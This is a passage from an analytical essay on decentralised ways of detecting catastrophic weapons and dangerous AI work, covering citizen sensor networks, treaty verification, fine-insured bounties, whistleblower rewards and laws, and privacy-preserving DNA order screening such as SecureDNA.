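Fischbach, a lawyer for the US government writing in a personal capacity, proposed in 2018 that volunteers should carry detectors for the intelligence agencies. Small sensors attached to phones would measure gamma radiation. Buses, fire engines and ambulances could carry the larger instruments needed to detect chemical weapons. He expected portable DNA sequencers to make it possible to detect biological weapons, but acknowledged that nobody had yet built a suitable portable sensor for chemical and biological weapons.

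A central server would compare each reading with earlier readings from the same place. If several detectors showed an unusual rise, software would use their positions to locate the source. Fischbach thinks this would work well in crowded cities, where more readings make it easier to establish the normal level. It might also catch lone attackers, who leave few messages to intercept but probably lack the equipment to seal a weapon well.

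His main evidence is a test at Purdue University in Indiana in July 2007. A man hid a backpack containing radioactive cobalt-60 in a car park. Fifteen minutes later the state's transport department received a tip and sent out a team with detectors attached to their phones. They detected raised radiation within five minutes and found the backpack two minutes later.

The test was easier than the real task because the team knew there was something to find and the server already had a map of normal radiation on the campus. Cobalt-60 also emits very penetrating gamma rays, while highly enriched uranium emits much weaker ones, most of which a few millimetres of lead can stop. The network would be better at finding a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, than at finding a nuclear weapon.

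Fischbach does not estimate how many volunteers the system needs. The number depends mostly on the detectors' range. Suppose that a detector can pick up the source from 20 metres away and an attacker carries it one kilometre through New York. Any detector within a strip 40 metres wide, with an area of 0.04 square kilometres, could pick it up. If volunteers spread out at random, the chance that at least one does is 1 − *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of detectors in such a strip. A 95 per cent chance requires *m* = 3, or 75 detectors per square kilometre, which is about 58,000 for the whole city. If the source stayed in one place, the city would need nearly 1.9 million. Real volunteers would also cluster in some districts and leave others without detectors.

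If each of the 58,000 detectors took a reading every minute and one reading in a million was wrong, the network would produce more than 80 false alarms a day. Requiring two neighbouring detectors to agree would eliminate nearly all of these if the detectors failed independently. It would not eliminate alarms from patients who had recently received radioactive medicine, because both detectors would be measuring real radiation. Requiring two detectors on the attacker's route would also increase the required number of volunteers to about 92,000.

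Fischbach wants Congress to protect participants by law. They could leave at any time, and the system would collect only locations and readings, with nothing to identify the device. Private organisations would store the data, and only a small group of trained government operators could search it. The government could not use a volunteer's report as evidence against that volunteer. A panel from government, industry and civil-liberties groups would audit the system and investigate false positives.

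These protections are stronger than a promise not to look, but they have gaps. A series of locations that begins at the same house every morning can identify someone without a name. Fischbach also recommends the system partly because it would give the government information it probably could not collect itself without a warrant. He argues that this is fair because people volunteer and have no right to conceal such weapons, but that argument holds only as long as the sensors detect nothing else.

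The government would receive the alarm, decide whom to search and make the arrest. Volunteers would help the state detect danger, but they could restrain the state only through the few people who represented them on the panel.

### Safecast

A public radiation network, Safecast, already exists. Volunteers founded it within weeks of the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, when residents had little detailed information about how much radiation had reached their own streets. The volunteers fixed Geiger counters with GPS to their cars and posted the readings on a public map. Safecast also publishes its detector designs, so it meets Peterson's demand for openness.

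Carolynne Hultquist and Guido Cervone, in *Citizen monitoring during hazards* (2018), put Safecast's collection at 50 million measurements, most of them from Japan. Safecast says the total has since passed 100 million. Hultquist and Cervone compared the volunteers' readings around Fukushima with an aerial survey by the American and Japanese governments and found a strong correlation. The check was fairly demanding because the two groups used different instruments and had no common source of error. The results could not match exactly, since an aircraft averages radiation over a wide area and a car measures it along a road.

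Safecast succeeded under favourable conditions. The contamination covered a large area and lasted for years, so volunteers could repeat a doubtful reading. They wanted the results for their own families, and the Japanese government did not stop them. By contrast, someone carrying a shielded radioactive source through a city would be gone before volunteers could repeat a measurement. Safecast's logs also show where the drivers went, although the drivers chose to publish them.

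### From Rotblat's duty to report to JASON

Citizens can help check whether states comply with treaties, as well as protect their own neighbourhoods. This is called societal verification, and its best-known advocate was the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1944 he left the project to build the first atomic bomb, and he later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament. In a 1993 book on abolishing nuclear weapons, he proposed that every state joining an abolition treaty should pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. His proposal relied especially on scientists and technicians, because a secret weapons programme needs them.

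A legal right to report treaty violations offers little protection if the violator controls the courts. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents seized him abroad, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his disclosure did not reveal a violation of it. Rotblat's law would need foreign governments willing to protect people like Vanunu, and perhaps to pay them.

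Outside groups can sometimes check compliance with treaties at less risk. In the late 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, installed earthquake sensors around Soviet nuclear test sites. The Federation of American Scientists, which took part in the wider project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, considers this an early model of public verification. The work required Soviet consent, but it showed that private scientists could get access that governments had long argued about.

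In 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran had a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and called it a plant for making fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, then examined commercial satellite pictures and correctly identified it as a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. Neither group needed Iran's permission. However, the exiles wanted to replace the Iranian government, so their word alone would have been poor evidence.

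The US government later asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise it, whether such methods could work more widely. In *Open and Crowd-Sourced Data for Treaty Verification* (2014), JASON concluded that they could usefully supplement inspectors and spy satellites, but warned that practical experience with them was still limited.

### What phones and cameras can detect

JASON was most precise about earthquake sensors. Phones contain accelerometers, which measure movement, and can record the shaking from an underground nuclear test. They are far less sensitive than scientific instruments, but combining many of them reduces random errors. The number of devices needed is roughly

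*N* = (5 × *n* × √*B* / (√3 × *a*))²

Here *n* is the device's noise, *B* the range of frequencies it records and *a* the strength of the shaking. The 5 is a safety margin against mistaking noise for a signal, and √3 allows for measurement in three directions. JASON estimated that a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock produces shaking of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ metres per second squared 370 kilometres away. About ten sensors costing $140 each, recording a 10-hertz range of frequencies, could detect it.

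JASON estimated that 400 iPhone 5 handsets could match one good seismometer, but its stated formula and noise level give about 3,700. The lower figure fits a frequency range of 1 hertz instead of 10. JASON calculated that the world's 1.5 billion smartphones could match nearly 4 million good seismometers. At 3,700 phones per seismometer, the total is about 400,000, still far more than the few thousand research instruments in use. But phones lie on beds and tables instead of being fixed to the ground, and JASON noted that nobody had shown that their errors would cancel out as the formula assumes.

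The cheap dedicated sensors look more promising. People in earthquake zones have their own reason to install them, because a network can give seconds or minutes of warning. South Korean sensors would be 300 to 400 kilometres from North Korea's test site, and North Korea could not switch them off. Detecting a smaller test, of 0.1 kilotons, would take about 30 times as many sensors at the same distance. A country can also weaken the shaking by setting off the bomb in a large cavity.

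Radiation is harder to detect from a distance. Air absorbs gamma rays within a kilometre or two, and other kinds of radiation within a few metres at most. JASON also pointed out that a well-run nuclear plant should not raise radiation above the natural level, so a public network would detect accidents but probably miss a secret enrichment plant that worked properly.

A phone camera can register gamma rays, but at a very low rate. The sensitivities that JASON lists imply that a camera would record one count of normal background radiation every 11 minutes at best and every eight hours at worst. A detector costing more than $1,000 would record about 70 counts a minute. Phone cameras could therefore warn their owners of a serious release, but finding a hidden source would usually take better equipment.

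Images give more direct evidence because people can often recognise what they show. The sharpest commercial satellite images improved from 80 metres per pixel in the early 1970s to 25 centimetres, the finest resolution the US government allowed in 2014. Sharp images cover small areas, so JASON suggested using frequent, coarser ones to notice changes and sharp ones to examine them. People now follow the construction of AI data centres in much the same way.

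Ordinary cameras and online posts can record events that nobody expected. After a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, a researcher worked out its path from drivers' dashboard cameras. In July 2014 an American intelligence analyst found a post in which Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine claimed to have shot down a military cargo plane, minutes after the crash of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which had 298 people on board. The post mattered because the separatists had not yet realised what they had hit, but someone hiding a weapons programme has time to be more careful.

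### Planted data and suspected spies

JASON considered deliberate deception one of the hardest problems. A government could post false readings or photographs through thousands of accounts, so a large number of reports would not show that they were true. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces their random error by a factor of ten, but it does not correct an error or a lie that they all share. JASON concluded that only confirmation from an independent source could reliably validate the data.

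Background detail helps to expose some fakes. Every earthquake sensor also records distant storms and small tremors, so a forger would have to match what neighbouring stations recorded at the same moment. The shadows and buildings in a photograph can show whether someone took it where and when they claimed. Checking photographs this way was more reliable in 2014 than it is now, because image-generating software can easily produce plausible backgrounds.

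A government can also cut off the data. In August 2019 a radioactive explosion killed several people at a Russian missile test site near the village of Nyonoksa. Within days, several Russian stations in the official network that monitors the nuclear test ban stopped transmitting. Such a gap in the data is suspicious, but it doesn't show what happened. A government could shut down private sensors inside its borders even more easily.

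JASON warned that a single false alarm could do lasting damage to trust in a treaty. It recommended using public data mainly to show inspectors and intelligence agencies where to look, and left governments to decide whether to act.

Citizens who monitor treaties could be accused of spying. JASON wrote that the line between open sensors and "spy gear" is thin, and that even a reward for photographs of weapons could make it riskier to carry a camera near them. But it also suggested that American agencies could copy public websites about nuclear sites and add secret information to their copies, and that embassy staff should look for useful open data abroad. A government that arrested a volunteer as a spy could quote these suggestions to justify the arrest. Volunteers would be safer if they published their data or sent it to an international body, though neither would protect them from a police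 state.

### Dangers that give off no signal

A sensor can find only what reaches it, but a nuclear explosion shakes the ground for hundreds of kilometres, so distant sensors can detect it. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* notes that ordinary people have no private reason to trade in uranium or do anything that resembles a nuclear test. Monitoring for these activities therefore intrudes very little on their lives.

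Some chemical weapons are detectable too, because they release gases that absorb particular wavelengths of infrared light. JASON expected that people in Syrian cities, where chemical attacks had killed many civilians, would have been eager for networked detectors. A carbon dioxide sensor cost only about $100, but no cheap device could detect low concentrations of hydrogen fluoride, a gas that can reveal a leak from a uranium plant. A sealed container also releases very little gas until someone opens it.

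Biology is much harder to monitor. A dangerous virus in a closed flask gives off no radiation or distinctive gas, and the laboratory around it may look like any other. The Foresight Institute thinks that distinguishing harmful work from harmless work would require monitoring at the scale of molecules, with "almost unimaginable surveillance levels". Sensors in sewers and airports can detect a pathogen only after it has escaped or infected someone. Detecting it then could still save many lives if a vaccine or treatment was available.

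Biological alarms are also hard to interpret. Since 2003 the US government has run BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 areas. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 149 detections of listed organisms by 2014, none of them from an attack. Bacteria related to those organisms live naturally in soil and animals. Volunteers with cheaper instruments would give officials more detections to explain.

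This kind of monitoring works least well for software. The Foresight Institute contrasts cyber attacks and AI with weapons that leave something physical to observe. Measuring a computer's heat or photographing a data centre from above reveals little about what the computers are calculating.

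## Paying people to report violations

Several proposals would pay insiders to report violations, so that the state would not have to watch everybody else. The engineers who run an AI data centre know things that no outside sensor can detect, and some of the technicians, suppliers and accountants who work with a secret weapons laboratory could prove what it is doing.

### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the most detailed version of this idea, the fine-insured bounty. Whoever proves a violation receives a reward out of the violator's fine, and insurance guarantees that the fine gets paid. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, applies this to all of criminal law.

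The state would still define crimes and set a fine and a bounty for each. Everyone would have to carry insurance covering at least a few million dollars in fines. Anyone could act as a bounty hunter, collecting evidence at their own expense and taking it to court. If the court convicted, the insurer would pay the fine and the hunter would receive the bounty. If it acquitted, the hunter would get nothing and would be liable for any harm done in pursuing the case.

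Hanson mainly wants the law to apply to the police as well. Officers often refuse to testify against each other, but under his system anyone, including a rival bounty hunter, could earn a bounty by proving an officer's crime. People would then have a reason to watch officials as well as neighbours. The system depends on judges, who would keep most of the remaining discretion. One reader of the post objected that judges have often excused people like themselves and would probably acquit the officer in a police state.

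In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson suggests a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of conviction, with an allowance for enforcement costs. If a crime does $1 million of harm and courts convict half the violators, the fine is about $2 million. This formula fails for the largest catastrophes. At $1 million a life, a 1 per cent risk of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of $80 trillion, which no insurer could pay. The fine would have to depend on what violators and their insurers can afford.

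### A bounty on dangerous AI work

*fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, a LessWrong post that calls its own idea a "hare-brained scheme", imagines Arkansas imposing a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and giving the money to whoever reported them. An employee who reported ten colleagues would collect $10,000. Each new recruit would increase both the reward for betraying the project and the number of people who might do it. The $1,000 figure is arbitrary, and the post favors a much larger one.

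*The Goal*, on the anonymous advocacy site Extinction Bounties, develops the plan. The plan would leave existing AI models legal but probably fine people for training more powerful ones. Such training takes expensive chips and specialist staff, so sellers and colleagues would have some idea of it. Insurers would audit AI laboratories to avoid paying the laboratories' fines. The LessWrong post adds that someone with a history of buying the chips might pay a higher premium, as a driver does after running red lights. Supporters conclude that the state needs courts but no surveillance system of its own.

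Much of the surveillance would still happen, but insurers would do it. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson suggests that clients could lower their premiums by wearing ankle bracelets or letting the insurer read their emails. In his original post, he says someone with many convictions might be able to afford insurance only by agreeing to live on a gated work farm. He presents these as contracts people choose, but they have little choice if insurance is compulsory and they can't afford the alternative. The LessWrong post includes a scenario in which someone spreads a computer virus to record how people use their chips, then sells the results to insurers and bounty hunters.

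Extinction Bounties would avoid most of this by covering only a few catastrophic technologies and not requiring the general public to buy insurance. It leaves open whether software engineers should have to. It also says the definition of the offence should probably stay "a little fuzzy". Vagueness is a bad idea when the fine is meant to bankrupt people. The paper acknowledges in *The Catches* that vague rules could frighten researchers away from useful work, including work on AI safety. A fixed limit on computing power would be easier to obey and easier for a court to apply.

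### What fifty insiders would do

If each of *n* insiders would report a project with probability *r*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If 50 insiders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. With ten insiders it is 40 per cent. A bounty that doubled each person's chance to 10 per cent would raise the figure for ten insiders to 65 per cent, but a violator who works alone has no insiders who could report them.

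Insiders seldom decide independently whether to report, because they share a leader, an employer and often a belief in the work. Suppose that half of all projects have completely loyal staff, while in the other half each person reports with probability 10 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that someone reports a project of 50 people is about 50 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if everyone decided independently. Aum Shinrikyo had dozens of members working on chemical weapons, and it still released sarin gas in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had killed members who wanted to leave. Nobody had offered the others a large reward and a safe place to live, so the case shows how strong loyalty and fear can be, but not whether a bounty would overcome them.

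The formula also counts only people who understand what they are seeing. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee during the Second World War, and most did not know that they were enriching uranium for an atomic bomb. An AI company could similarly tell most of its engineers that a large training run was legal.

The chance of a false accusation also rises with the number of employees. If each of 50 employees at an innocent laboratory had a 0.1 per cent chance of making one, about 5 per cent of such laboratories would be accused. Out of 1,000, that would be about 49 laboratories, few enough for courts to examine each case properly.

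### Violators whom a bounty would miss

Bounties are most promising against projects that need many people who know about the work, such as an enrichment plant or the training of a very large AI model. They offer much less protection against one biologist with a dangerous virus, or one programmer who removes the safeguards from an AI model that someone else released. Extinction Bounties concedes that a person could in theory build a superhuman AI alone, but considers it unlikely.

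Domestic rewards would also miss violations by governments, because a state that runs a forbidden project will not pay its own employees to expose it. The money and protection would have to come from abroad, as with Rotblat's proposed duty to report treaty violations.

Members of the apocalyptic residual do not care about fines, but a bounty could still help to stop them if they need helpers who do care about money. Hanson acknowledges that a bounty hunter who sees someone about to commit a crime might wait for it to happen and then claim the bounty. The law must therefore make a much earlier step an offence, such as acquiring the equipment or starting the forbidden training run, so that the hunter can claim while the attack can still be prevented.

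Another problem is that some violators cannot pay. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes seizing their assets and then jailing them, perhaps with remote work to pay off the rest. Jail may deter a well-paid engineer, but it doesn't raise money for the informant's reward. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer had agreed to cover the violator, and the most dangerous people would be the least likely to buy it. A public fund could guarantee the reward instead.

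The size of the bounty relative to the fine also matters. If the informant receives the whole fine, a team can have a friendly member report everyone and hand the money back, so the fine costs them nothing. If the bounty is much smaller than the fine, the informant can sell his silence. Extinction Bounties gives the example of a laboratory that faces a $50 million fine and pays an informant $15 million to keep quiet, when the official bounty is only $10 million. Both are better off, and the project continues. Hanson would ban most contact between hunters and insurers to prevent such deals, but this would also stop a hunter from warning an insurer that a client was about to break the law. For dangerous technology, a simpler solution is for the court to shut down the project as well as collect the fine. This removes the benefit of a friendly report, but an informant could still sell his silence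 before the case reaches court.

### The SEC's whistleblower awards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, already runs a large reward scheme. An informant whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people, and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people.

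The size of the awards varies so much from year to year that someone deciding whether to risk a career can't plan around it. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives totals of $600 million in fiscal 2023 and $255 million in 2024. The total fell to $60 million in 2025, then rose to more than $158 million for 65 people in the year to September 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of that year.

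Informants also depend on the agency's willingness to bring cases. Legal 500 counts 348 SEC enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 784 in 2023, although about 26,000 tips still arrived. Even a successful case may pay the informant nothing. In 2025 the SEC approved an award to someone who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff a great deal of time, but it had collected no money from the violator to share.

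The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, is closer to Hanson's idea. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and continue the case even if the government declines to join. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* cites Michael Bawduniak, who spent seven years documenting payments that his employer, the drug company Biogen, made to doctors. Biogen settled for $900 million in 2022, and he received about $266 million.

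The SEC's awards cannot prove the site's claim that even the best-hidden conspiracies reliably leak, because nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, offers better evidence from 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care but only 14 per cent in other industries. The False Claims Act often offers a reward in health care cases, because the government pays many of the bills. Health care differs in other ways too, but a gap this large suggests that money matters. Even with rewards, employees exposed fewer than half of the frauds that became known.

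Paying informants a share of the fine also gives them a reason to wait while the violation grows. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay. Investors may later recover the money they lose while an informant waits to report a financial fraud, but a delay in reporting a dangerous pathogen could let an attack happen.

People could use cheap AI to send so many useless tips that agencies struggle to find the useful ones. Schneier on Security's *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* notes that a sender loses nothing by filing a frivolous report, but the agency has to spend time on it. Lawyers quoted by Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, say that AI is already causing a surge in tips. The number of tips to the SEC did not rise between 2025 and 2026, though the two prolific senders make the two years hard to compare.

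### Reporting AI developers and chip smugglers

Most laws that cover AI protect informants but do not pay them. The exception is a bill that would reward people for reporting the smuggling of advanced chips that are subject to US export controls.

| Measure | Who could report | Protection | Reward | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents at developers of the most capable AI models | Right to sue over retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None | In force since January 2026 |
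| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Reinstatement and double back pay | None | Introduced in Congress in May 2025; apparently not law |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | People with information about illegal chip exports | Ban on retaliation | 10 to 30 per cent of fines collected | Introduced in Congress in April 2025; apparently not law |
| EU AI Office's reporting channel | People who work for or with an AI developer | Anonymous, encrypted contact; EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | None | Open since November 2025 |

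SB 53 does not cover many of the insiders in the calculation above, such as an engineer who trains a model but has no responsibility for its risks. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal acts, but an AI project can be dangerous without being illegal. The federal bill would cover more people, including those who report serious security weaknesses. If Congress does not pass the two bills before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

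Legal protection alone may not persuade many people to report violations. Dyck and his colleagues found that 82 per cent of the named employees in their study said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. An AI researcher may also own company shares worth millions of dollars, and a law against dismissal would not compensate them for that loss if their report ruined the company.

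The smuggling bill is more likely to produce a useful reward. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export, so a $10 million shipment could lead to a fine of $20 million and an award of $2 million to $6 million. A warehouse worker or shipping clerk might see the evidence and have little to lose by reporting it. But if the smuggler is using a foreign shell company with no assets, the government may collect nothing.

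### Surveillance deputies and the Texas abortion law

Brayne and colleagues argue that states are most likely to enlist "surveillance deputies" when both the state and the informant benefit. A bounty ensures that the informant benefits, and it works just as well when the law is terrible. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 gave bounty hunters a reason to capture people who had escaped from slavery, and punished anyone who refused to help.

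Texas used a similar method in a 2021 law, SB 8, which banned abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. The US Supreme Court's rulings at the time did not let states enforce such a ban. Texas therefore barred its officials from enforcing it and let private people, even those with no connection to the patient, sue anyone who performed or assisted a banned abortion for at least $10,000 per abortion. The legal scholar Ari Waldman, who reviewed Brayne and colleagues' article for Jotwell, calls SB 8 a perfect example of their idea. He notes that someone could sue for the money, out of opposition to abortion, or over a grudge against a doctor.

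Hardly anyone sued, yet the number of abortions in Texas fell by about half in the first month. Some women travelled to other states or ordered pills, so the total number of abortions among Texas women fell by less than the clinics' figures suggest. But the threat of ruinous lawsuits stopped most clinics from offering later abortions. This supports the claim that bounties can deter organisations even when they lead to few convictions. It also means a bad law can do most of its damage before any judge hears a case.

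The arrangement also made the state harder to hold to account, because no official enforced SB 8 and people who wanted to challenge it struggled to find one to sue. Waldman adds that constitutional limits on searches mostly bind the government, so it can avoid many of them by relying on private informants. Hanson leaves open how much privacy people would keep from bounty hunters, and he suggests that hunters might receive extra powers to intrude, in which case they could search like police officers while earning money from each conviction.

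Waldman describes how opponents of SB 8 used a bot to overload a website for informants by sending it false reports every ten seconds. Violators could do the same to a hotline for reporting violations of rules on dangerous technology.

Some supporters of a ban on advanced AI hope that moral disgust will lead friends, relatives and neighbours, as well as colleagues, to watch for forbidden work, without a state surveillance system. This would let people use reports to pursue private quarrels, and it could damage trust much as the Stasi's informers did. A large bounty would make these problems worse. The LessWrong post suggests that people might bring outsiders into Arkansas to collect the bounty on them, which could amount to kidnapping.

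### Limiting false accusations

Supporters rely first on the courts to deter false accusations. Under a fine-insured bounty, an accuser receives nothing until a judge or jury convicts, so inventing a story is usually a waste of time. But a defendant can spend a lot of money proving his innocence. SB 8 made this worse by preventing defendants who won from recovering their legal costs from the person who sued. Hanson's system would instead make hunters pay for the harm they caused, and insurers would defend people who could not afford a lawyer.

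A penalty for failed claims would discourage weak accusations. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of winning $1 million would lose money on average if a failed claim cost more than about $111,000. But a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory is building a catastrophic weapon is well worth investigating. A better rule would punish only people who knowingly lie. The SEC uses a milder penalty. It can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025.

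A legislature could also limit rewards to people who work for the organisation they report, or who supply it. Such people are more likely to have documents, and neighbours would have no financial reason to spy on each other. Disgruntled employees could still lie, but a court can compare their story with the company's records. The limit would also exclude a flatmate or sister who sees someone building a weapon at home, though either could still call the police without being paid.

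## Official monitoring with limits built in

Someone who makes a weapon alone has no colleague to report him, and a pathogen in a closed flask gives off nothing a public sensor could detect. Many writers therefore accept that officials must do some of the monitoring, and look for ways to make it narrow and hard to abuse. Officials can watch fewer places and people, or learn less about those they watch.

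### International ownership of the dangerous parts

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy for controlling atomic energy. Acheson turned to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal agency that built dams and power stations. The board's leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

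The consultants concluded that banning bombs and sending inspectors would fail if the nuclear industry stayed under national control. A plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make the explosive for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. Governments would suspect one another and push their industries as close to making a bomb as the rules allowed. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the best nuclear engineers, few of whom would want a career checking other people's work.

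The consultants instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium in quantity. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as research with small reactors. This would make inspection much simpler, because anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rule, whatever their reasons. The Authority would also do research, which would attract good engineers and help them recognise a secret project.

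The plan would have spread the Authority's plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would then not gain a large lead, and the seizure would clearly warn everyone else.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, with punishments that no state could veto. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to foreign control of its industry, and it wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The plan never took effect. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who built the bomb favoured such proposals but had little influence by then.

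The IAEA later adopted roughly the arrangement the consultants had rejected, in which international inspectors check national plants. It has worked better than they predicted, since only nine states have nuclear weapons. But Iran and North Korea owned their enrichment plants and could shut the inspectors out, the weakness the consultants had described.

Common ownership of an enrichment plant can keep uranium out of national hands, but staff can still take away the knowledge of how to enrich it. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up a joint enrichment company, Urenco, in the early 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, copied its centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

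### DNA from a few suppliers

Bostrom's proposal to leave DNA synthesis to a few monitored companies would also give officials fewer places to watch. But these companies would compete, and one that skipped the checks could charge less and deliver faster. Bostrom sees a similar weakness in today's rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens. Countries do not coordinate these rules, so someone with bad intentions can look for a country where they are laxer.

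The DNA synthesis industry is already fairly concentrated. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, report that members of one industry group voluntarily screen an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. Some customers prefer to own a synthesis machine to keep their trade secrets from suppliers. If everyone had to order from a handful of companies, each company would learn far more about other people's research.

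### Learning only what is needed

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) introduces structured transparency, which means controlling who learns what, when they learn it and what they may do with it. Its example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else in it, whereas a guard who opens the bag also sees the owner's letters and medicines. Ben Garfinkel, a co-author, has also argued in a talk on the future of surveillance that monitoring could become less intrusive and more accountable without becoming less effective.

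Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles. Anyone who receives a piece of information can copy it and use it for something else. Useful facts also come bundled with others. For example, a driving licence that proves someone's age also reveals their address. And an auditor who checks for misuse usually has to see the data, so somebody has to watch the auditor. Cryptography can separate bundled facts and let an auditor test data without reading it, but it can't make people forget what they have seen, so it helps most when nobody hands over the raw data.

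### Screening a DNA order

SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, does this for DNA. A customer's order may be a trade secret, and a complete list of hazards could help someone who wanted to make one or avoid detection. The system compares the two without revealing either, as Baum and colleagues describe:

1. The customer sends a sequence to a DNA supplier, whose computer cuts it into short overlapping pieces.
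2. The supplier's software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to separate computers called keyservers.
3. The keyservers transform the disguised pieces with a secret key and return them, without learning what they were.
4. The supplier removes its random number. It now has a code for each piece, but not the key that produced the codes.
5. The supplier sends the codes to a database that holds the hazard list in the same coded form. The database looks for exact matches but cannot read the order or the list.
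6. The database tells the supplier whether to accept or refuse the order. It also sends signed, dated proof that it checked the order against a particular version of the list.

A laboratory with permission to work on a listed pathogen can attach an electronic certificate from its biosafety officer, and the system then lets the order through.

The disguise works because the supplier can undo its own step after the keyservers have done theirs. The software turns a piece of DNA into a number *m*, chooses a random number *b* and sends *m^b*. The keyservers raise this to their secret power *k* and return *m^(bk)*. The supplier cancels *b* and is left with *m^k*.

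A small example uses only remainders after division by 23, with *m* = 4, *b* = 3 and *k* = 5. The supplier calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. The keyservers calculate 18⁵, which leaves 3. In this arithmetic, raising a number to the fourth power cancels the earlier cube, so the supplier calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. Calculating 4⁵ = 1,024 directly also leaves 12. The keyservers received only 18, which could have come from a different piece and a different random number. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards to *k*.

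The secret key is necessary because the pieces are short. With an ordinary code, either side could encode a huge number of possible pieces and look for matches. The keyservers prevent this by limiting how many requests they answer.

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components, all of which SecureDNA tries to provide.

| Component | Meaning | In DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
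| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | Keyservers and the database handle only disguised or coded pieces |
| Output privacy | The answer does not give away the rest of the data | The supplier learns about matches, not the whole list |
| Input verification | People can check where information came from | Certificates identify suppliers and authorised laboratories |
| Output verification | People can check that the work was done properly | The database signs a record of each check |
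| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use alone | Several keyservers must cooperate |

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused about 0.4 per cent of them. They report no random false alarms, because every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. But the customers were presumably ordinary scientists, so most of the refusals would still have stopped people who posed no threat. Exemption certificates are meant to let such customers through, and the workload looks manageable, since the team expects fewer than 100 initial refusals a day worldwide.

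The SecureDNA team estimates that $50,000 of central hardware could screen all the world's DNA synthesis for five years, not counting staff or the suppliers' own computers. Bostrom's Panopticon would cost more than $1 trillion a year, though it would also watch for weapons made without ordered DNA. SecureDNA's designers expect advances in protein design to make screening gradually less effective.

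### Three keys of five

Anyone who held the whole key could decode both the orders and the hazard list. SecureDNA's design therefore divides the key among five keyservers, any three of which can apply it together. It uses a method that Adi Shamir, a co-author of the paper, published in 1979.

Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer hides it in the formula 7 + 2*x* + *x*² and gives each of five people the result for a different *x*, from 1 to 5. Their shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three shares determine the formula. The first three people, for example, can calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. If only the first two cooperate, the third share could be anything, so the secret could be anything too. In SecureDNA, each keyserver applies its own share of the key and the supplier combines the results, so the keyservers never reassemble the key.

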